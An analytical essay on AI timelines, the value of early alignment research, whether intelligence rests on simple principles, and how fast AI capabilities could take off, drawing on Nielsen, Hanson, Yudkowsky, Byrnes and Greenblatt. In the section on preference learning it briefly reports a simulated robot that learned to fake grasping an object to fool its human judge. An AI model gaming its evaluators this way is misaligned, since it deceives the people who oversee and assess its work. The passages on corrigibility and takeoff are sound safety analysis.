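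Ord's schedule assumed a fairly long wait. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, about 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended putting more effort into course-setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, then turning more to specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so following his plan now means doing more technical research even on the survey's dates, and doing it urgently if timelines are shorter.

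Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2014, Tomasik took a position between the two. He thought early work was probably valuable even if AI progressed slowly, but not enormously so, because society would do more of the work as the topic became more prominent. Within a year, Bostrom's book had prompted discussion in almost every major news outlet, far sooner than Tomasik had imagined. This supports his view that society will respond, but it suggests that one early piece of work can make that response come sooner.

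### Early work whose fate is known

Computer science has an encouraging example of abstract work that lasted. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have known a lower limit on how many comparisons it takes to sort a list. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders, and seven at most 128. Any method that sorts five items by comparing pairs will therefore sometimes need at least seven comparisons. For a million items, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 18.5 million.

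This limit still holds long after the computers of its time have gone because it doesn't depend on hardware. It does assume that the method sorts by comparing pairs, so methods that sort numbers by their digits can avoid it. Some other limits apply only to certain machines. An ordinary computer may have to check every item in an unsorted list of a million, but in 1996 Lov Grover found a method that would let a quantum computer search the list in about a thousand steps. So abstract work can last for decades if it states its assumptions exactly. But safety research also has to deal with the peculiarities of particular systems, which a mathematical limit doesn't describe.

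Learning from human preferences is the best of these examples for the case for starting alignment research early. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second neural network learned to predict the answers, and the AI learned to act in ways that this network scored highly. OpenAI began applying the method to language models within about two years. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it was becoming a standard part of training them.

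Developers kept the basic procedure but not the game-playing networks, and they have since changed parts of the procedure too, for instance by letting AI models make some of the comparisons. The procedure still has a weakness that the researchers noticed at the time, which is that it rewards whatever looks good to the judge. One simulated robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This weakness becomes more of a problem as an AI's work gets harder for people to check.

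Both sides can cite this example. Research on small systems proved useful for much more capable systems of a different kind, so it helped to start before those systems existed. But the researchers had working systems to experiment on, as Hanson recommends, and they were only about five years ahead of the more capable ones. Companies might also have developed the method without any interest in safety, because it made chatbots much easier to use and sell.

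The logic-based safety research of about 2014 has had much less practical use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied idealised agents that reason by formal proof. One problem was how such an agent could trust a more capable successor. Before approving a successor that acts on what it proves, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that a consistent logical system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Under the simplest approach, each agent could therefore approve only successors that used a weaker system than its own.

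The mathematics is still correct, but developers don't train language models with it, and those models don't choose their actions by formal proof. MIRI's question of how to build an AI that accepts correction and shutdown, a property its researchers called corrigibility, has remained more relevant. MIRI's early mathematical proposals did not solve the problem, but safety researchers now test language models for corrigibility. Hanson also credits people worried about AI risk with pushing decision theory, the study of rational choice, in new directions when it had been rather stuck.

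We cannot determine from three examples how much early work is worth doing, or how much of it stays useful, which the marginal-value formula requires. They are not a random sample, since people remember successful projects and forget many failed ones. They also show only whether the work survived, while Hanson and Ord are asking whether the same people would have achieved more by waiting. Answering that for preference learning would require knowing how quickly researchers in 2022 could have invented it from scratch, with better tools and with language models to try it on. They might have needed only a few months. MIRI's logic-based research was meant for AI far more capable than people, and its usefulness for such systems remains untested.

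## The case for searching for simple principles of intelligence

Hanson would wait because engineers can't study how to control a machine that nobody has designed. An alternative is to look for ideas that apply to any intelligent machine, much as the limit on sorting by comparison applies to any computer that sorts that way. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen asks whether such ideas exist.

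Nielsen thinks a short set of powerful ideas may explain intelligence, though he finds the evidence inconclusive. He also thinks researchers should act as if an extremely simple algorithm exists, although he doubts anyone will ever find one. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other, because they depend on different evidence. Facts about brains and genes are relevant to whether simple principles exist, while the value of the search depends more on what people tend to discover when they look for something that may not be there.

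### Precedents from other sciences

Nielsen argues that it would be unwise to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence just because thought looks complicated, since other complicated phenomena have turned out to have simple explanations. In the sixteenth century, stars, planets and comets seemed to behave in entirely different ways, and Nielsen writes that only a foolish optimist would have expected a few principles to explain them all. Newton's theory of gravitation then did so, and it also explained the tides and the flight of projectiles. Mendeleev's periodic table brought similar order to chemistry, and a few rules from quantum mechanics later explained the table itself. Natural selection accounts for the diversity of life.

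The examples support that modest conclusion, but they can't show how likely a simple explanation is, because he chose only successes. In 1780 the Scottish physician John Brown attributed all illness to too much or too little stimulation. His theory won followers across Europe, but it was wrong, and medicine still has no single principle that explains all illness.

The precedents also differ in what they let people do. An astronomer who knows Newton's law and a planet's position and velocity can predict where the planet will go. Natural selection explains why elephants exist, but nobody could use it to design one, and evolution took billions of years to produce them. A short account of how minds arise could also be correct but leave nearly all the work of making one to computation.

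In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter observes that the simple theories of physics describe virtually everything in the universe, although they are very hard to compute. His theoretical agent, AIXI, is an extreme example of a simple principle of intelligence. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted predictions. The definition fits in a line of mathematics, but no computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some never finish. A short recipe for a kind of general intelligence therefore exists in theory, but it is harder to say whether there is one that real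 machines can run.

### How much the genes specify

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, but it grows from genetic instructions that contain far less information than a full map of those connections. Understanding intelligence may therefore not require understanding every connection, and there may be a simple algorithm to find.

Nielsen estimates how much genetic information distinguishes human brains from chimpanzee brains. He puts the total genetic difference between the species at 125 million base pairs, the letters of DNA, out of about 3 billion. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, which gives 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share of the difference concerns the brain, so he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or some thirty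 King James Bibles. He thinks a group of specialists could perhaps understand that much between them.

To describe the brain's wiring, Nielsen allows ten numbers per connection and arrives at about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times the genetic figure. The genes therefore can't list every connection. He infers that they specify a broad architecture and some basic principles, and that these are enough for a child in a reasonable environment to grow up intelligent.

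His figure of 125 million matches the early comparisons. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) counted about 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*. In *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, Varki and Altheide estimated that the insertions and deletions contain about 90 million letters. Adding the single-letter changes brings the total to 125 million.

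Complete genomes have since raised the figure. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced six ape species, including repetitive regions that earlier projects left out. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome did not align one-to-one with the comparison genome, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. *Beyond the 99%*, a newsletter article about the results, puts the difference between people and chimpanzees at around 15 percent. That would be about 465 million letters, nearly four times Nielsen's figure. The table applies his method to each estimate.

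| What the genetic figure includes | Bits | Wiring description is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Half the difference from chimpanzees, at 125 million letters | 125 million | 560 million times |
| Half the difference from chimpanzees, at 465 million letters | 465 million | 150 million times |
| The whole human genome | 6.2 billion | 11 million times |

The last row matters most, because it includes every gene that people share with chimpanzees and requires no guess about which DNA affects the brain. It also avoids a gap in Nielsen's method, which counts two bits to identify each letter but omits the bits needed to specify its place in the genome, about eight for a typical single-letter change. With those included, the 35 million single-letter changes alone would need about 330 million bits. Even the entire genome is far too small to list the brain's connections.

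The number of DNA letters that differ between people and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how much their brains differ. According to *Beyond the 99%*, two chimpanzees can differ from each other by up to 9 percent, and nobody needs new principles to explain each chimpanzee's mind. But a slight change in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active can alter how the brain develops. Most of the genetic difference between people and chimpanzees lies in noncoding DNA, some of which has this role. Yoo and colleagues also identified genes unique to people that other researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

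Nielsen's comparison leaves out much of what makes a person intelligent. DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it, just as a program does nothing without a computer. Experience also adds far more raw information than the genes do. By one estimate, a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 2 quadrillion bits in ten years, or some 340,000 times the information in the whole genome, although much of it is repetition. Culture contributes too, because Nielsen's standard is a machine that matches human thought, and much of human thought depends on language, mathematics and other things that nobody invents alone.

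A short description may also be hard to find or understand. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the genes for a large brain, and there are too many possible programs of even a thousand bits to try them all. The arithmetic therefore supports the view that the instructions for a human brain are compact, but it gives much weaker support to Nielsen's hope that people will be able to understand the principles in them.

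### Rewired ferrets and the one-algorithm hypothesis

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, performs the same basic operation everywhere. Areas that handle sight, sound and touch look broadly alike under a microscope, and he thought they differed mainly in what they were connected to. Palm founder Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. The idea also influenced the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng, who promoted the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis in talks around 2010. He hoped that engineers could find that algorithm instead of writing separate programs for vision, hearing and language.

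The hypothesis allows for some innate structure. One version, from a paper summarised in *Towards machine intelligence* (pinouchon, 2016), assumes that a newborn brain has a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple prewired circuits, and that it can then learn all significant mental algorithms.

Nielsen treats an experiment on ferrets as evidence that simple principles of intelligence exist. Surgeons can redirect a newborn ferret's vision by removing some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from its eyes and cutting the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the part of the cortex that handles hearing. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the approach began with experiments on newborn hamsters.

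Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns at different tilts to four rewired ferrets and imaged activity in their auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, cells that prefer the same tilt sit together in patches, and some of these patches meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. (The cells respond to the tilt of lines, not to the direction a light comes from, as Nielsen describes it.) The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels. Its cells were as selective about tilt as those in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets, whereas the auditory cortex of two other normal ferrets showed no response to the patterns.

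The new map was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, with about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre and larger, less regularly spaced patches. Long-range connections within the rewired cortex were more regular than those in normal auditory cortex but less regular than those in visual cortex. So the visual input had changed the circuits of auditory cortex a great deal but had not turned it into visual cortex.

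In a companion study, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound. They then presented light where only the rewired pathway could detect it, and the ferrets responded as they had been trained to respond to light. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding this way. Before that, they could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than through the normal pathway. These are basic tests of vision, and the light test didn't require the ferrets to use the information about tilt that made the new map so striking.

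Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the results but draw a narrower conclusion from them. The areas that first receive sight and sound already have similar circuits. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in the same layer, where neighbouring cells amplify some of them and suppress others. The auditory cortex could therefore process a new input in much the same way. The companion study had suggested something similar. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the surgeons had sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different structure.

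Evidence from human brain injuries also counts against the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any job. Babies who have a stroke around birth often have lifelong disabilities, although their brains should be at their most adaptable. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but Makin and Krakauer point out that they use matching areas on the right, which already help process language in other people. But even if every area used the same learning algorithm, one area might fail to take over another's work because it lacked the right connections. The evidence therefore counts more strongly against the idea that areas are interchangeable than against the idea that they learn in the same way.

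### Many mechanisms and innate grammar

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his "Society of Mind" theory that a mind consists of many simple processes that work in different ways, and that intelligence comes from their diversity. Nielsen quotes him: "The trick is that there is no trick." Minsky noted that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which contribute to different mental activities.

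Studies of behaviour support the same conclusion. People in every known culture have music, dance, pronouns, verbs and swear words, and specialised brain areas are in similar places in different people. Damage to one area can leave a person unable to recognise faces but with most other abilities intact. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for a general learning algorithm to learn how to walk.

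Nielsen replies that different regions may still develop from common principles, much as planets and comets move differently under the same law of gravity. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any variety could come from some deeper principle. A useful version has to specify the common principle and what it rules out. Mountcastle's version does, because it would be wrong if neuroscientists found that different areas of cortex learned by very different rules.

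The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with knowledge of how language works, because they learn to speak quickly from limited examples. English speakers turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who relied only on word order might move the first "is" and ask, "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, even though they hear few examples that would teach them to avoid it.

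Language models weaken the argument, because they learn grammatical English without being programmed with its rules. But they usually learn from far more text than a child hears, so Chomsky's explanation of why children need so little could still be right. In 2023 he and two co-authors also objected that such models could learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as human ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on ordinary English and on altered versions, such as English with shuffled words or with rules that required counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This suggests that a general learning method without an innate grammar can still have some of the same language biases as people, although the experiments covered only a few artificial languages.

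Chomsky's position is also less opposed to simple principles than Minsky's, because something innate can still be simple. In his later work, he reduced much of the innate machinery of grammar to one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can then be combined again. His view mainly conflicts with the hope that one learning algorithm explains language along with everything else.

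Overall, the evidence suggests that a compact set of instructions sets up much specialised structure and a learning process that much of the cortex may share. This involves more than one algorithm, but could require far fewer mechanisms than a separate one for every mental ability.

### Why search for something that may not exist

Nielsen bases his case for the search on the value of optimism rather than on this evidence. He argues that an unjustified optimist often discovers more than a pessimist with better reasons, because the optimist tries new things. Researchers who look for a very short program may learn enough to write a longer one that works. At a debate about AI in the 1980s, the mathematician Jack Schwartz suggested that some of the promised advances might be a hundred Nobel prizes away. Nielsen agrees that the field needs many powerful ideas and thinks people should search for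 them optimistically.

A false theory can still lead to a discovery if precise data can test it. In 1596 Kepler published the false theory that the five regular solids, such as the cube, determine the spacing of the planets' orbits. He wanted better measurements to test it, which helped bring him to the astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose data led him to discover that planets move in ellipses. Newton spent decades on alchemy and wrote perhaps a million words about it without a comparable result, since alchemists had no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer.

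The argument is therefore strongest when failed attempts require few resources, produce useful results, and can be recognised as failures. Research on learning algorithms often meets these conditions, since a programmer can test an idea on a small network in an afternoon. They are harder to meet when an idea only works at a very large scale, because researchers may wrongly reject it after small tests.

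Optimism is also more useful when a few researchers have it than when everyone does. If most of a field is already pursuing one approach, an optimist exploring another is more likely to find something new. A funder can support several such optimists without sharing their confidence. Tomasik gives a similar warning about governments, that acting as if something is true need not mean believing it.

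Suppose the by-products of a year's search are worth b, the same people could achieve c by doing something else, and complete success has a probability p and a value V. The search is worthwhile if

b + pV > c

Nielsen thinks p is practically zero for a very short program, so his argument depends on b being larger than c. That condition is plausible for a few curious researchers but not obvious for a whole field.

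The inequality also assumes that success would be good. V could be negative if the algorithm would let people build AI that nobody could control. Suppose the by-products are worth 2 units a year more than the alternative, and the chance of complete success is 1 in 1,000 a year. The search is then harmful on balance if success would do more than 2,000 units of harm. For AI that could cause human extinction, the harm might be far greater. A researcher who brings the discovery forward by a year is responsible for less of the harm than one who makes a discovery that nobody else would make. But publishing a short algorithm would be especially hard to undo, because anyone could copy it.

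Nielsen doesn't discuss this problem. His reasoning is most persuasive for research that explains how existing systems learn, where useful by-products are likely and a sudden leap in ability is less so. It is weakest for an open search for a much more powerful learning algorithm, especially one whose results the searchers plan to publish at once. (Whether such a discovery would make takeoff faster is a separate question.)

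### Short programs and vast amounts of data

Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines of code or fewer, or describe a very simple intelligent neural network. Programs that train language models make this harder to judge because they can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published one called nanoGPT, with about 300 lines for the network and 300 for training it. On eight powerful processors, it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about four days.

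The basic procedure for training a language model is short enough to describe in a paragraph. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then measures how much probability the network gave the token that came next. It adjusts millions of internal numbers, called parameters, to raise that probability, and repeats this many thousands of times with new text.

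nanoGPT's 600 lines rely on vastly longer software libraries, and companies write much more code to prepare data, coordinate thousands of processors and train a model further after it has learned to predict text. The ability to answer questions also lies in the parameters the program produces, rather than in the program itself. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a broadly similar design, and its largest version has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits. If a line of code averages 40 characters, nanoGPT's 600 lines take up about 190,000 bits, so Llama's parameters take up roughly 34 million times as much space as the program.

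In comparing genes with the brain's wiring, Nielsen counts the genes as the instructions for intelligence and leaves the rest to growth and experience. By the same standard, a language model's short training program is the instructions, and the text it trains on is the experience. His doubt about a thousand-line program then looks weaker than when he wrote it, though people disagree about whether the resulting models match human thought. His doubt stands if the program must contain everything that makes it intelligent, but the human genome would fail that test too.

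The amount of experience is quite different, however. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age thirteen. Meta trained the Llama model on over 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. People wrote nearly all of that text, so the model also starts from a record of what intelligent people have worked out.

Evolution may have given children a head start that language models lack, but it could pass on only what fits in the genome. The genome's 6.2 billion bits are about a thousandth of the space that the Llama model's parameters take up. Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, which must help, but vision can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind learn to speak and reason well. Something that fits in the genome lets people learn from far less language than language models do, which is arguably better evidence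 for undiscovered compact principles than anything in Nielsen's essay. What the genome provides could still be a large collection of useful tricks, as Minsky would expect, rather than one idea.

### Who is still searching

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, cites people's more efficient learning as a reason to look for new ideas. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI was returning to an age of research after several years of companies mainly making models larger. He thought models generalised far worse than people do. Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain people's ability to learn them, so he suspected that people have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but would not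 describe them, so outsiders could not test them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, expects the principles of intelligence to be simple and the contents of minds to be hopelessly complex, so he wants researchers to build general methods that discover those contents for themselves. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they face a long series of new tasks. The networks kept learning if the program followed a simple rule of regularly resetting a small number of their least-used units, though this is far from a complete theory of learning.

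François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that fit the examples.

Other researchers have used the ARC puzzles to show how much very small systems can do. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built a network with 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, a practical method related to Hutter's rule, and it solved about 20 percent of the puzzles in a public test set. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has 7 million parameters and improves its answer by passing it repeatedly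 through the same small network. It solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC and 8 percent in the harder second version. Much larger models have scored higher, and they can also hold conversations and write software, which neither small system can do. These results are good evidence that compact methods can handle some kinds of abstract reasoning, but not that such methods extend to intelligence in general.

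Hawkins is also still working on his theory of the cortex. His Thousand Brains Project has published an open-source system called Monty, which learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them, as a person might explore a cup with a fingertip. Several copies of the same learning unit can examine different parts of an object and vote on what it is. Monty's developers have tested it on 77 household objects in simulation. Language, mathematics and planning would be much harder tests of whether copies of one learning unit are enough.

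Theorists of deep learning are looking for compact laws that describe networks people already use. One practical success came in 2022, when Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to scale a network's initial values and learning rates so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the network grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 percent of the compute needed for one full training run of the larger model, which did better than OpenAI's published results for a model of that size. The theory predicts which training settings will work, but not which abilities the trained model will have.

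## Simple principles, takeoff speed and safety theory

If general intelligence depends on a few ideas, whoever finds the last of them could pull far ahead of everyone else. Suppose a new kind of AI must become a thousand times more efficient to go from a laboratory curiosity to outperforming people. If a single insight provides the whole gain, the team that has it is a thousand times more efficient than a rival without it. If the gain comes in improvements of 20 percent each, the team needs 38 of them, and a rival who is two behind still has about 70 percent of the leader's efficiency. Rivals can also copy or buy many of these improvements, and outsiders can see the systems getting better along the way.

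People who think intelligence rests on simple principles tend to expect a fast, unipolar takeoff, while people who think it needs many tuned parts and a lot of data tend to expect a slow, multipolar one. The connection is weak, because a simple principle may need enormous computers before it does anything useful, so its benefits may arrive only as fast as the computers do. A system with thousands of parts could also improve quickly if AI did the tuning.

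### Architecture and accumulated content

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a mind's basic design matters most. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, but only humans have built rockets. He inferred that modest changes in design can increase ability enormously, and that a small team with the right design could overtake the rest of the world.

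Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its overall design) from its content (its knowledge and specialised skills), and thought content mattered far more. He believed people surpassed chimpanzees because they could pass on what they learned, which let culture accumulate, and that a species can make that gain only once. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984. He also expected specialised firms to supply AI components to one another, as they do in other industries.

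Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes a later post in which Hanson recalls his nine years as an AI researcher. In that time, Hanson never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He argued that there are hundreds of separate kinds of learning, and that a small team could hardly get far ahead in all of them. He had been out of the field for twenty years when he wrote the post, so his experience is weak evidence about modern neural networks. Tomasik adds that in his own work, the data usually mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

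DeepMind's game-playing programs gave both sides new evidence. In 2015 the company described a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It used the same network design and settings for every game, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but researchers had to train a separate copy for each game. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, fit his view more clearly. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design, started with only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

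Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because the program played Go better without centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson replied that a better tool for a narrow class of games was weak evidence about the far wider range of tasks in an economy. Unlike most other tasks, Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice for itself.

Language models have since proved Yudkowsky and Hanson each partly right. One fairly simple design can translate, write software and answer legal questions, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's hundreds of separate kinds of learning. But the design needs trillions of words of accumulated human writing to be of much use, and large companies rather than small teams have built the leading models, both of which fit Hanson's view better.

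### Byrnes's case for a simple core

Byrnes defends something close to Yudkowsky's old picture in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), though his version doesn't need recursive self-improvement. He believes that language models will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, however much their developers improve them. People can do such things, so some algorithm can. Byrnes expects researchers to find that algorithm eventually, probably within 5 to 25 years, and he thinks it has a "simple(ish) core". His main evidence is the human brain, especially the cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm. (As the rewired ferrets show, the evidence for that is mixed.)

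He also expects the new kind of AI to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Once such a system does anything that looks like general intelligence, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* estimates millions. A team of fifteen could do thirty person-years of work in two years.

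Byrnes bases this low number on a difference in how the systems learn. A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful quickly but hard to improve beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so almost anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing impressive work at all. Once it could do impressive work, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies.

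Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff shows how Byrnes differs from other people who expect a fast one:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the system / difficulty of improving it

Forecasters who expect language models to lead to a fast takeoff usually think that effort and difficulty will both rise, but that effort will rise more because AI will do the research. If effort grows a thousandfold and difficulty tenfold, improvement becomes a hundred times faster. Byrnes expects a similar speedup from difficulty falling to a hundredth of its present level while effort stays the same.

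Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives the main reply in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that an inefficient version of a new kind of AI will exist before an efficient one. Developers will run it on large clusters and combine it with language models, so its abilities will partly continue the existing trend. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. He adds that a simple core need not be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years.

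Greenblatt also questions how easily AI can move past human level. He estimates that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, gained two to four standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a far superhuman one at 7.5 would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top experts, he expects each tenfold increase to bring only about 1.2 standard deviations, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

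If compute grew fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, the climb would take two and a half to four years at AlphaZero's rate and about seven and a half years at the slower rate. But that assumes the developers already use all the compute they can get. If their first system ran on one graphics card, they could rent thousands more within weeks. So the disagreement is mostly about how inefficient the first working version will be.

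Another commenter argues that evolution improves things only in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. A reply compares the algorithm to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (2024), the blogger niplav makes the same point about software, where an algorithm that is 99 percent finished usually gives no benefit.

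Individual algorithms can bring large gains. One of niplav's examples is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total. A list of a thousand numbers contains 500,500 stretches, and the obvious method checks them all. Kadane's algorithm finds the answer in a single pass through the list. But niplav concedes that many surprising algorithms are faster only on problems too large to occur in practice. A half-finished neural network also tends to work badly rather than not at all, which makes Greenblatt's crude early version more likely.

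Cheaper compute makes Byrnes's scenario easier to imagine. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that the computation in a human lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 to run in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Small laboratories could then afford many experiments at that scale. But a sceptic in the same discussion notes that several newer network designs match the Transformer, the standard design for language models, without clearly surpassing it. This suggests that the designs share a bottleneck, though it could be a limit of the whole approach, as Byrnes would expect.

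His claim is hard to test in advance because he expects the new AI to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence. A lack of warning signs therefore doesn't count for or against it. He does make one prediction that could be proved wrong, that language models will never carry out large, open-ended projects alone. If they do, a more efficient algorithm might still exist, but other powerful AI would already have changed the world by the time it arrived.

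### Large and small steps in earlier technology

AI Impacts looked for past cases of sudden progress, using Grace's measure of a jump's size, which is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had studied 37 technological trends and found ten events that jumped more than a century ahead on at least one metric. Nuclear weapons increased the energy in a given weight of explosive by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance from roughly 40 degrees above absolute zero to 93.

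Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. We can't use the study to estimate exactly how rare they are, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people suggested that they contained a jump. Some of the jumps had little to do with insight. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship mainly because its backers were willing to pay for it. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a fast takeoff, since they changed the balance of power, but Tomasik thinks they may be an outlier.

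Hanson's evidence from research citations covers many more cases. In 2008, Filippo Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the resulting distribution looked much the same in every field. Their fitted curve implies that the top 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of citations, and the top 10 percent about 44 percent. If AI research resembles other fields, a few papers matter much more than the rest but no single paper dominates.

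However, citations are a poor measure of what an idea lets people build. A paper that increased efficiency a thousandfold would not receive a thousand times as many citations as one that doubled it. Tomasik looks at performance instead and finds that the most important advances in machine learning reduced error rates by perhaps half. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, cut the error rate on a standard test from about 26 to 15 percent. That improvement was commercially important but far smaller than the gains in a fast takeoff.

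### Where the gains in language models came from

Language models allow a more direct test. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

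Few of the component changes saved even half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Counting published improvements separately can therefore make a field look more productive than it is.

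Two changes mattered much more, and their benefits grew with scale. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage at once. The second was a new rule for dividing extra compute between network size and training text. Under the "Kaplan" rule of 2020, developers with ten times as much compute would train a network about five times larger on less than twice as much text. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 multiplies both network size and text by about 3.2.

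| Change | Gain in training efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | about 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360, so the shares use logarithms. A short formula shows why the Transformer's advantage keeps growing. Suppose the avoidable part of a network's error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute and a higher α means that extra compute helps more. If the old design has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, the new design's advantage in compute is proportional to

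C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If α₁ is 85 percent of α₂, each hundredfold increase in compute doubles the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where the Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one.

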